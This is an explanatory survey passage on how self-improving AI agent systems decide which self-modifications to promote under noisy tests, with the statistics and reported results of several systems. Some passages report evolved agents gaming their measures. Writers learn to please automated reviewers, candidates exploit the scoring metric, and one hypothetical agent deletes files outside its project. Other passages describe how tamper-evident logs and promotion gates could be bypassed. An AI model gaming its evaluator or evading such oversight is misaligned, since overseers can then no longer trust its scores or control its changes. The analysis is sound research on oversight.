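| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

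The Huxley version scored best, but its lead over the Darwin version was two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and about as small on Polyglot. The difference in computing time was much larger. The Darwin version used 2.4 times as many CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. Much of this difference probably comes from scheduling, because the Huxley version starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free. A system that chooses its parents by another rule could do the same.

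Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three systems, compared with $22,000 for the original Darwin run on SWE-bench. Most of that difference comes from their use of cheaper models, not from how the systems choose parents. Scores from separate papers are also hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) points out that the Darwin version's 50.0% and the Huxley version's 56.7% come from different models, and cites a later system that reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks with yet another model.

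In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests and GPT-5 mini as the model, the Huxley version raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks that don't overlap with SWE-bench Verified, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model. This supports the claim that the search can match human designers on this kind of task, but not that it can beat them.

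To support the approach, Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true CMP of every version could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are perfectly repeatable, that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. It does not cover the pooled estimate, which can be wrong.

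Iacob and colleagues also use the pooled rule to choose parents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. They describe the Huxley search as needing fewer samples than the Darwin search.

### Comparing versions that took different tests

Pooling adds up results as if all tasks were equally hard. Wang and colleagues noticed that when many tasks ran at once, the easy ones tended to finish first, so a new agent's earliest results were mostly successes. Many agents passed their first ten tasks, then their success rates fell quickly. This early advantage faded only after about 50 tasks.

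*RoboPhD* (Borthwick and Ash, 2026) evolves agents that turn plain-English questions into database queries. It compares the agents by Elo rating, which avoids comparing success rates from different tests. In each round, three agents answer the same 150 randomly chosen questions, and the system then updates their ratings. Under Elo, which comes from chess, a player's rating rises after a win, and rises more if the opponent's rating is high. An agent that scores 62% on a hard set of questions can therefore gain rating, while one that scores 65% on an easy set can lose it.

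The three places in the next round go to the current winner, a newly evolved agent and one of the two highest-rated agents, picked at random. A strong agent can therefore return after one bad round, but this rule makes less use of old versions than the Darwin or Huxley rules do. An agent's rating changes only when it competes, so one that has dropped out of the top two can return only if a higher-rated agent falls below it in the ratings.

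## How a change earns promotion when test scores are noisy

An archive can keep weak versions with little harm, because a stored version has no effect until the system picks it as a parent. A version needs to pass a stricter test if it will go into use or become the ancestor of all later versions. The usual test is champion-challenger selection, in which the champion and the challenger attempt the same tasks and the system promotes the challenger if it does well enough compared with the champion.

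It is hard to say how well is well enough, because the scores are noisy. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next without any change to its code. A false promotion happens when a challenger that is no better than the champion gets promoted by luck. Promotion rules differ in how much they protect against this:

- Accept everything. Each candidate becomes the base for the next one. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, though not with a single champion.
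- Accept ties. The challenger has to score at least as well as the champion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, use this rule to test self-improving agents.
- Accept only a strict win. AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's program for running training experiments unattended, keeps a change only if it improves the score.
- Require a margin. The challenger has to lead by some set number of tasks.
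- Require a confidence bound. The lead has to be so large that luck would rarely produce it, at an error rate fixed in advance.

A system can keep several top versions instead of one. GEAR, Jeddi and colleagues' system for evolving training scripts, keeps a small group of elite scripts. A new script can join by beating the weakest member, by scoring within noise of the best member while using less memory, or by scoring slightly below the weakest member while being clearly different from all of them.

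### What a win is worth

Suppose the champion and the challenger each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and the test has 60 independent tasks. The number of tasks the challenger solves plus the number the champion fails has the same distribution as the number of heads in 120 fair coin flips. The challenger wins if this total is more than 60.

The chance of exactly 60 heads, a tie, is C(120, 60) / 2<sup>120</sup> = 0.073. The remaining probability splits evenly between the two agents, so a challenger whose change does nothing still wins outright with probability (1 − 0.073) / 2 = 0.464, or about 46% of the time.

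A margin of ten tasks makes a false promotion much less likely in a single comparison. The challenger now needs at least 70 heads, which has a probability of 0.041. But the loop makes many comparisons, and over 30 independent ones the chance of at least one false promotion is 1 − (1 − 0.041)<sup>30</sup>, or about 72%.

The margin also blocks real improvements. The table shows how likely a challenger is to be promoted in one comparison if it is no better than the champion, and if it truly solves 60% of tasks when the champion solves 50%.

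| Rule, on 60 tasks | Equal challenger | Challenger ten points better |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% |
| Accept ties | 54% | 88% |
| Accept only a strict win | 46% | 84% |
| Require a ten-task lead | 4% | 26% |
| Require a confidence bound for 30 rounds (a 28-task lead) | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last row uses a formula from Wei, Guan and colleagues. If the system compares K candidates in each of T rounds, on m tasks per round, and wants the chance of any false promotion to be at most δ, the challenger's lead as a share of the tasks must exceed

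√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

With one candidate per round, 30 rounds, 60 tasks and δ = 5%, the required lead is 46% of the tasks, or 28 tasks. The formula sets a high bar because it holds for any pattern of scores. If every task were known to be a coin flip, a lead of 17 tasks would be enough. A lead of ten percentage points would pass the general formula only with about 1,280 tasks per round, and each round needs new tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in total.

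Real tests are usually less noisy than coin flips, since most agents solve some tasks every time and never solve others. If both agents always solve 20 of the 60 tasks and always fail another 20, only the remaining 20 are uncertain. An equally good challenger still wins 44% of the time, so a win alone is hardly better evidence than before. But its chance of winning by at least ten tasks falls to about 0.1%. Choosing a sensible margin therefore requires knowing how much an unchanged agent's score varies.

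### Accepting everything and accepting only wins

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the first and third rules in *Scale and Selection*. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm by looking at screenshots of a 3D interface and moving a virtual gripper. A second agent reads the full record of each attempt and proposes one change to the first agent's harness. Both agents use the same language model, which stays fixed.

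With 100 attempts per round and every change accepted, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, then fell to 34% by round 8. It was 38% in round 10, when the researchers stopped the run. The rate also fell in runs with fewer attempts per round. With five, it went from 40% to 0% within 20 rounds. Each bad change stayed in the harness, and later changes built on it.

The same loop did better when it promoted only strict winners. Over 30 rounds with 100 attempts each, success on the training cases rose from 41% to 60%. The researchers then tested the final champion on held-out cases, which had played no part in proposing or choosing changes. It succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts, compared with 51 for the original harness.

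They repeated the 30 rounds with smaller batches:

| Attempts per round | Training success, start to end | Promotions | Held-out success (original harness: 51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 8 | 67% |

With five attempts, the training score doubled from one success to two, while the held-out score fell slightly. In the run that accepted everything, the original harness also scored two out of five on the same cases, so the single promotion may not have reflected any improvement. Small batches produce many ties, which the strict rule rejects. This is partly why the smaller runs promoted so few challengers.

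Wei, Tan and colleagues ran only one campaign for each batch size, so luck could easily explain the differences among the three smaller batches. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point held-out gain with 100 attempts. The team also ran held-out tests on 20 evolved harnesses from these campaigns, some promoted and some rejected. The promoted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%, so an individual promotion decision only weakly predicted quality on new tasks.

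Another weakness of the published algorithm is that a champion keeps the score it won with. Suppose a champion truly solves half of all tasks but won with a lucky 36 out of 60. A challenger that truly solves 55% would beat that score about 18% of the time. If the champion were retested for each comparison, the challenger would win about 68% of the time. Reusing the old score halves the testing needed for each comparison, but one lucky result can then block real improvements for many rounds.

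### Measuring the noise

The simplest way to find out how much a score varies is to test the same agent again. Li and colleagues use an agent that never changes, which they call a frozen control. It takes the same 40 held-out coding tasks four times, on the same schedule as the agents that evolve. With DeepSeek v4 Pro as the model, its highest and lowest scores differed by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 percentage points in three repetitions of this series. In the third, its score fell from 62.5% on the first test to 52.5% on the last. Someone comparing only those two scores would have reported a ten-point decline in an agent that had not changed.

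Li and colleagues then subtract the frozen agent's gain from the evolving agent's gain. In the first repetition, one method of rewriting instructions gained 7.5 points while the frozen agent lost 7.5, so the method's excess gain was 15 points. They count an excess gain as evidence of improvement only if it is larger than the range of the frozen agent's four scores, which was 7.5 points here.

Seven of nine DeepSeek runs (three methods, three repetitions each) passed this check. With two other models, GLM and MiniMax, most runs failed, and no method passed in every repetition on all three models. The check is also more lenient than it looks, because the excess depends on four noisy scores, two from each agent, and so varies more than either agent's score alone. All three methods in a repetition also share one frozen agent, and on DeepSeek that agent's score happened to fall every time, which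 made every method look better.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of agents that runs machine-learning experiments. The result of training a model varies with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so the system measures this variation. If a new training script beats the champion by less than the measured variation, the system promotes it only if a second seed confirms the improvement. Without this check, a lucky run could become the champion, and all the teams would build on it.

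This noise gate reserves the extra testing for small gains, where it is most useful, since a large gain doesn't need a second run. But two wins are still modest evidence. In the coin-flip example, an equally good challenger would win two independent comparisons in a row about 21% of the time.

### Best-belief scores

Sometimes versions have taken very different numbers of tests. A version that passed 6 of 10 has a higher success rate than one that passed 55 of 100, but there is much less evidence for it. Iacob and colleagues handle this in the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a best-belief score. For a version with S successes and F failures, it is a low quantile of the distribution

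Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

Iacob and colleagues also use a Beta distribution to describe a coding agent's plausible success rates, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but they base it on one version's own results. They plot the 5th percentile, which is the success rate that the version exceeds with 95% probability.

| Results | Success rate | Distribution | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | Beta(7, 5) | 0.35 |
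| 55 of 100 | 55% | Beta(56, 46) | 0.47 |

The version with 100 tests scores much higher. To overtake it, a version with ten tests would have to pass eight, which would give it a best-belief of 0.53.

The system uses this score to choose its final agent once the budget runs out. It uses the same score on a fixed set of trusted cases to decide whether a new evaluator replaces the old one, and the old one stays if they tie.

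A best-belief score corrects for unequal testing, but it doesn't require a challenger to win by a convincing margin. If two versions have taken the same number of tests, the one with more successes always has the higher best-belief score, so any lead is enough, as with a strict win. Iacob and colleagues show that if every estimate is within η of the true score, the version with the highest estimate can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaces. Estimates accurate to within three points could therefore allow a six-point drop.

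### Why a test wears out

Reusing the same tasks to decide promotions gradually fits the system to the quirks of those tasks, and requiring a larger margin doesn't solve this. Each promotion depends partly on those quirks, and each later candidate starts from a version that happened to suit them. This can happen even if no agent ever sees the tasks, because scores on them determine which versions are kept. The champion that scored 70% on ten robot cases and 54% on new tasks is probably an example.

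This is why Wei, Guan and colleagues require a new validation set in every round, drawn after the system has fixed its candidates. They note that neither keeping the tasks secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes the dependence. Few benchmarks have enough tasks for this, so most researchers split the tasks they have. Iacob and colleagues split theirs into three groups. The agent that proposes changes can see results from the first, the system selects versions on the second, and the researchers use the third only after the search. The third group gives a fair estimate of the final result, but it can't prevent false promotions during the search.

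### The Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof of benefit before each rewrite. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test meant to keep the chance of even one false promotion, over the whole life of the system, below a chosen level δ.

They treat δ as a budget and give each attempt at promotion a share of it. One of their schedules gives attempt k the share

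α<sub>k</sub> = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the chance of a false promotion is at most 2.5% on the first attempt, 0.83% on the second, 0.045% on the tenth and 0.0054% on the thirtieth. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the system runs, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms in the sum cancel. The chance of at least one false promotion is at most the sum of the separate chances, even when the errors depend on each other, so it is also at most δ. Failed attempts use up their shares too, and a restart must not reset the count of attempts.

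One of the tests works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each task, bets a fraction λ of its current money that the challenger will do better than the champion. If X is +1 when only the challenger succeeds, −1 when only the champion does and 0 otherwise, the money after n tasks is

E<sub>n</sub> = (1 + λX<sub>1</sub>)(1 + λX<sub>2</sub>) … (1 + λX<sub>n</sub>)

If the challenger is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/α is at most α. The system promotes the challenger if the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 for the first attempt and 18,600 for the thirtieth. With λ = 0.25, that takes 17 wins without a loss for the first attempt and 45 for the thirtieth. The system can check after every task and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

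The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The system must fix the challenger and its share of the budget before it draws the confirmation tasks, and those tasks must be a fair sample of the ones that matter. The scoring rule must stay the same, and the challenger must be unable to alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues put all of these in a protected layer outside the part that can change.

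One demonstration tested two changes to an image classifier that had to tell apart 100 kinds of object. For each change, the system trained copies of the current model at different learning rates, picked the copy that did best on development images, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first attempt, the new model alone was right 3,941 times and the current model alone 954 times, so the system promoted the new model. In the second, the new model had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but the counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the current model. On a further set of images that neither decision had used, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. Two attempts are too few to show whether the long-run error rate holds.

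Simulations provide better evidence on that, and on how much extra testing the error budget requires. In one, which Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 times, the system spent 40 rounds adjusting a numerical method for computing integrals. When a short screening test decided promotions, 76.5% of the runs contained at least one false promotion. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. Giving every attempt the same 5% error rate, with no overall budget, also produced no false promotions, and it needed fewer comparisons than the budget and ended with a very slightly higher success rate. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced false promotions from between 3% and 4% of runs to about 0.2%, but the final results were worse. Nearly all the errors it prevented were promotions of changes that made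 no difference.

### Allowing a proportion of mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate on harnesses for answering questions and writing code. They used three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of each combination and 30 rounds per run. One version promoted no changes, and the other promoted three across all its runs. Each run had 200 validation examples, far fewer than the 25,000 draws in the image experiment. According to Wu and colleagues' formula, a simple fixed-size test needs about 2,000 comparisons on the first attempt and 3,900 on the thirtieth to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

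Gao, Qi and Cui propose a looser standard. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of promotions that are bad, instead of the chance of any bad promotion. One mistake matters less among ten promotions than among two, so the error allowance for each round grows with the number of earlier promotions, up to a cap. With the settings in their experiments, the allowance is 1% in the first round and about 5% after four promotions. A language model can shift allowance towards candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its predictions are poor. The gate also requires more evidence when a task has appeared in earlier rounds.

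A greedy gate accepts any win, and on average 45.6% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The final gains were still close, at 23.6 points for the greedy gate and 24.8 for TRUST, because the greedy gate also promoted far more of the real improvements, which nearly made up for its errors. The two gates differed more in stability. The greedy gate's agents lost an average of 5.0 points in their worst decline during a run, and TRUST's lost 0.05. This favours TRUST for an agent that people use while it is changing. If only the final version matters and the developers can test it carefully at the end, false promotions do less harm than their number suggests.

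The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiments, TRUST counted a promotion as bad only if the new version was at least ten points worse, and it allowed up to 30% of promotions to be bad.

### What a reported gain leaves out

An average score can rise for reasons users would not welcome. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four methods of evolving a harness to two starting agents on two benchmarks, one with 97 banking tasks and one with 89 computer-terminal tasks. They ran the 16 evolved agents and the two starting agents eight times on every task. This let them separate reliability, the average success rate over all attempts, from coverage, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once.

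Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 cases and coverage in 10. But every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting agent never had, and failed every attempt at some that its starting agent could solve. In one case, the agent lost ten tasks, which would have made it worse for anyone who relied on it for those tasks. Its reliability still rose by 5.2 points and its coverage grew by three tasks, so it must have gained 13 others.

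Some of this turnover is probably due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. If an unchanged agent makes two sets of eight attempts, nearly half the time it will solve such a task in one set but not the other.

Of the 11 agents that became more reliable, eight cost more per attempt, but a higher price can still be worthwhile. One evolved agent covered 56.7% of the banking tasks in four attempts, more than its starting agent covered in eight, and cost less overall. On tasks not used in the evolution, reliability improved in 10 of the 16 cases.

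Wang, Wang and colleagues also replayed promotion decisions on stored candidates and found that stricter rules can discard useful versions. An archive eases this problem by keeping versions that fail promotion as possible parents.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that budgeting for errors cannot fix a badly chosen objective. A larger test can't fix one either. If no task in the benchmark contains a repeated string, agents with and without the faulty replace command from the earlier example will score the same, whether the benchmark has 60 tasks or 60,000.

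Rare failures can also disappear into an average. Suppose a change raises the share of bugs an agent fixes from 50% to 55%, but once in a thousand runs the agent deletes files outside its project. A test that counts only fixed bugs supports promotion, and adding more tasks of the same kind makes the evidence look stronger. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers the average score but doesn't limit how bad the worst outcome can be. A more precise test will also more reliably promote a candidate that raises its score by exploiting the measure.

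## What an epoch fixes and what may change between epochs

If a test measures the wrong thing, someone has to change it. But if it changes in the middle of a search, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. One way to deal with this is to divide the search into epochs and allow the test to change only at the checkpoints between them.

Developers also use epochs for other purposes. At a checkpoint, strong versions may replace weak ones, or a change may have to pass a set of controls before it takes effect.

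### Epochs as selection intervals

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that trains many neural networks side by side. Each network has its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In one common form of the method, every network repeats this cycle:

1. Train for a set number of steps.
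2. Compare its score with the scores of the others.
3. If it is in the bottom 20%, copy the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, then continue training.

An epoch here is the stretch of training between two comparisons. During an epoch, a network's settings stay fixed while ordinary training changes its weights. On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best networks from populations of 40 averaged 106% of human performance. Random search, which trained the same number of networks without copying or changing settings, reached 93%.

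Each epoch has to be long enough for a network to learn something under its new settings. Jaderberg and colleagues used epochs of 1 million to 10 million steps of play for games and 2,000 training steps for translation. Comparing networks too early can discard the better settings. Suppose two networks both score 30. One has a low learning rate, gains 5 points in the next million steps and then stops improving. The other has a high learning rate and gains 1 point per million steps for the next 20 million. After one million steps, the low-rate network leads by 35 to 31, so the high-rate network may discard its settings and copy the low-rate one, even though it would have led by 40 to 35 after ten million steps.

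Real learning rates behave much like this. Lowering the rate improves the score immediately, so population-based training lowers it from the start, according to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), a follow-up by two of the same researchers. Good hand-designed schedules often keep the rate high for much of training.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured the long-term loss in performance on five simulated robots, using 32 networks and comparing them every million steps. On the Walker2D robot, population-based training scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, while random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, population-based training had risen only to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. Random search also finished ahead on three of the other robots, and the two methods nearly tied on the fifth.

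Longer intervals helped, but the best length depended on the task. Of the four intervals Doulazmi and colleagues tried, 50 million steps worked best on one robot and 25 million on another. Most of the longer intervals still beat random search, which uses no selection. But a long interval also lets poor networks use computation for longer.

Their own method runs four groups with different intervals. If a network in a slow group beats one in a fast group, the fast group copies both its weights and its settings. If the fast group's network is better, the slow group copies only its weights, because its settings may help only in the short term. The method scored 9,545 on Walker2D and beat the two simpler ones on all five robots.

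Checkpoints can also serve different purposes at different times. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) evolves reward functions, which are programs that score a learning agent's behaviour. In most of its experiments, the first checkpoint comes after a million training steps and is a quick screen for failures. Later ones come every 10 million steps. At each checkpoint, a model that can interpret images ranks the agents from pictures of their behaviour, without seeing their true success rates. If the model ranks the agents wrongly, better spacing between checkpoints won't correct the error.

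### Epochs with a fixed yardstick

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace a poor judge during the search. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. In its coding runs, each version in the archive is a workspace that contains a coding agent, a code reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three. An epoch has five steps:

1. Freeze the current reviewer. It judges the patches of every coding agent until the next checkpoint.
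2. Continue the search. The meta agents produce new workspaces, each with its own coder and reviewer. The new reviewers are challengers and do not yet influence the coders' scores.
3. At the checkpoint, compare the reviewers on an anchor, which is a fixed set of cases with trusted answers.
4. Replace the current reviewer only if a challenger has a strictly higher best-belief score, the cautious estimate described earlier.
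5. If the reviewer changes, erase the scores that depended on the old one.

The anchor varies with the task. Iacob and colleagues use accept-or-reject decisions on human-written papers for paper reviewing, and human grades for grading Olympiad proofs. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, the anchor pairs a patch that passed the benchmark's tests with one that narrowly failed. The failed patches pass 91% of the individual tests on average, so they are hard to tell from the successful ones.

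Step 5 erases old scores so that the search doesn't compare scores given under different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers from writer A. A stricter reviewer takes over and accepts 12 of 20 papers from writer B, but would accept only 8 of A's. If A keeps its old score, it still looks better than B.

Replacing an evaluator erases only the scores it affected. Each score is stored with a record of the evaluators that affected it, so the results of a coder's executable tests remain when the reviewer changes. The system also keeps the patches, so when the search returns to an old version, the new reviewer can score them without running the coder again.

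Iacob and colleagues also ran a paper-writing search without erasure. The ranking of the versions hardly changed when a new reviewer took over, and replacements eventually stopped. With erasure, the rankings changed substantially and did not return to the old order, so erasure clearly affects the direction of the search. The final reviewers were right on 95.0% of anchor cases with erasure and 92.9% without, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so this comparison doesn't show that erasure produces a better reviewer.

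### What each change of evaluator can cost

A checkpoint after *c* evaluations can invalidate at most *c* scores. Suppose a search of 1,000 evaluations has checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 evaluations. Even if the reviewer changed at every checkpoint, the system would re-score at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 results. More generally, if the search has B evaluations and each checkpoint comes ρ times as far into it as the one before, the total number of re-scorings is at most

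ρB / (ρ − 1)

With B = 1,000 and ρ = 2, the bound is 2,000 re-scorings. Evenly spaced checkpoints could require 5,500 if placed every 100 evaluations, or 500,500 if placed after every evaluation. The Red Queen Gödel Machine usually stays below the bound because it re-scores only the versions it returns to.

The drawback of doubling is that each epoch lasts as long as the whole search before it. In this example, a bad reviewer that took over after 512 evaluations would guide nearly half the search.

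A replacement can also make the evaluator worse, by up to the 2η described earlier, if the estimates underrate the old one by η and overrate the new one by η. If η is three points, an old evaluator with a true score of 86% could measure 83%, while a new one with a true score of 81% measures 84%. Scoring every candidate on the whole anchor removes this error. Each replacement must then get at least one more case right than the evaluator it replaces, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases allows at most 100 replacements.

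A reviewer can enter the comparison after only five anchor cases. One that is right on all five has a best-belief score of 0.61, higher than the 0.52 of a reviewer that is right on 60 of 100. But a reviewer with a true accuracy of 60% gets five out of five about 8% of the time, so with enough challengers, one will probably do so by chance.

### Results with evolving evaluators

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a Huxley-style search in which agents could edit themselves but the evaluator stayed fixed:

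| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Tasks solved, of 28 held out | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Tasks solved, of 166 held out | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Average grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

On DeepSWE, the new system solved 23 tasks and the baseline solved 21, in one run of each. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the coding agent, at a setting that limits how long the model reasons. With more reasoning allowed, the new coder solved 24 tasks and the baseline 22 or 23. On Polyglot, the new system solved three more tasks than the baseline and used fewer tokens to find its best agent.

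It is also unclear how much the reviewers contributed on DeepSWE. The search produced its best coder after three changes of reviewer but before the final reviewer took over. All the earlier reviewers accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The gain may instead have come from luck, or from working on both jobs at once, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared, or changed both roles.

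Paper writing has no objective benchmark, so evolving evaluators could matter more there. The best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another writer reached 38.8% using about as many as the baseline. The panel included a reviewer from the new system's own search, which might have favoured its writers. The gain was similar with a published reviewer from the HyperAgents work that neither search had evolved, which accepted 12% of the baseline's papers and 40% of the best writer's. But no human reviewers judged the papers, so the writers may have learned to please automated reviewers in general.

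The result for proofs depends partly on the new system's own grader. Without that grader, the new prover averaged 4.03, the baseline 3.60, and a human-designed pipeline 4.08. The human-designed pipeline also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

Between epochs, the tasks can change instead of the judge. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and later checkpoints added wider and wider obstacles. The researchers then had the agents write rewards for jumping, a task they had not seen. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five searches with fixed tasks.

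### Judges that accept too much

A writer can also improve its score by adapting to a particular reviewer's preferences. When the reviewer was fixed, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end of one search, although only half of the papers in the human dataset had been accepted. In the main experiments, the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones.

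To counter this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine can build an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the pool collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score then becomes

p<sub>+</sub>/2 + p<sub>−</sub>/4 + r/4

where p<sub>+</sub> is its accuracy on human papers that deserve acceptance, p<sub>−</sub> its accuracy on those that deserve rejection, and r the share of the pool that it rejects. Rejecting everything scores 0.5, and so does accepting everything, so a reviewer can't do well just by being harsh.

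The search then chose a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of the new writers' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewers chosen without the pool and 88% for the baseline's reviewers. Iacob and colleagues consider it equally strict on human and AI work, but similar acceptance rates don't show that it judges both equally accurately. The score treats every paper in the pool as bad, and nobody checked whether some deserved acceptance.

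The same problem is easier to see on DeepSWE, where tests show which patches are correct. Nearly nine in ten of the patches that earlier reviewers accepted had passed their tests. A pool built from accepted patches would therefore mostly reward a reviewer for rejecting correct work. This may be one reason the final reviewer accepted only 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. Limiting the pool to patches known to be wrong would avoid the problem, but papers have no equivalent test.

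### What an anchor cannot guarantee

An anchor shows which of two evaluators agrees better with its trusted answers, but not whether either is good enough to guide a search. The early DeepSWE reviewers scored poorly on the anchor, but each took over because the one before it had scored even worse. A minimum score would have kept them out, though the search would then have needed another source of feedback.

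A higher anchor score also doesn't ensure better judgement of the work that the search produces. One DeepSWE reviewer scored 0.36 on the anchor, up from its predecessor's 0.22, but accepted 23 of 25 failing patches (92%), while its predecessor accepted 27 of 33 (82%). These counts are small, and the two reviewers judged different patches. But judgement could still get worse as the anchor score rises, because the anchor consists of existing patches and evolving coders may make mistakes that none of those patches contain.

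Iacob and colleagues list other limits. If the anchor is weak or biased, evaluators can drift towards its errors, and even human decisions on papers are imperfect. A good anchor also limits progress, because evaluators learn to apply the same threshold. Freezing an evaluator's code and prompts may not keep it fixed, because the company that provides the underlying language model can update it in the middle of an epoch, which changes the standard of evaluation.

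### Epochs as governance checkpoints

ADAAD, the Autonomous Development & Adaptation Architecture, is a program that rewrites its own code. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a release from April 2026. Here an epoch is a pass through a fixed series of controls, and a proposed change takes effect only if it gets through them. According to ADAAD's documentation, the main steps are:

1. Several agents compete to propose changes. The system favours agents with a good record, and an agent loses reputation when its proposal fails.
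2. A red-team agent, whose job is to find faults, writes up to five tests for parts of the code that existing tests miss. It can send a proposal back but cannot approve it.
3. The system scores the proposal on eight measures and checks it against a set of rules. Any violation ends the epoch.
4. The changed code runs against realistic traffic without being able to write to the live system. More errors or slower responses block the change.
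5. For high-stakes changes, at least two of three independent evaluators must approve.
6. A promotion gate reviews all the evidence and approves, returns or blocks the change. Critical changes also need human sign-off.
7. The system records the decision in a hash-chained log.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log can still hide a change by recalculating every later hash, unless an outsider has kept a copy of the latest original hash. Matching hashes also don't show that the entries were true when the system wrote them.

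The developers report that the system first modified itself on 13 March 2026. It identified a gap in its abilities, wrote a change, compared candidates in a sandboxed tournament, checked the rules, applied the change and logged it, and nobody intervened during the run. According to their timeline, they added the traffic test on 24 March, the red-team agent on 27 March and the three evaluators on 1 April, so the 13 March run is not evidence that those controls work.

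All of these claims are self-reported, and no one appears to have tested them independently. The documentation gives a command for replaying the March epoch, which should reproduce the same hash. A match would show that the run is repeatable, but not that the change was an improvement or that the gate cannot be bypassed. ADAAD's developers say no bypass exists, but to test that, an outsider would have to try to get a bad change past the gate.

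The documentation lists 23 rules for an earlier version of ADAAD and claims 231 enforced conditions for a later one. These figures may count different things, and neither measures how many harmful changes the rules would catch. The developers offer the governance code as a separate package, which they say includes the ADAAD promotion gate, a rollback engine and a log checker. The two downloads for version 9.75.0 of this ADAAD package are 1.2 and 1.4 kB. Files that small could hardly contain all of this code, though they might link to code in the main package.

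### What an overseer gets from each kind of epoch

| Use of the epoch | Fixed until the checkpoint | May change at the checkpoint | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection interval | A network's settings | The weights and settings of weak networks | Which networks are taking over, and with what settings |
| Fixed yardstick | The evaluator and scoring rule | The evaluator or the tasks | Whether a new evaluator did better on the anchor |
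| Governance checkpoint | The code in use | That code, if the change passes | The evidence and approvals behind each change |

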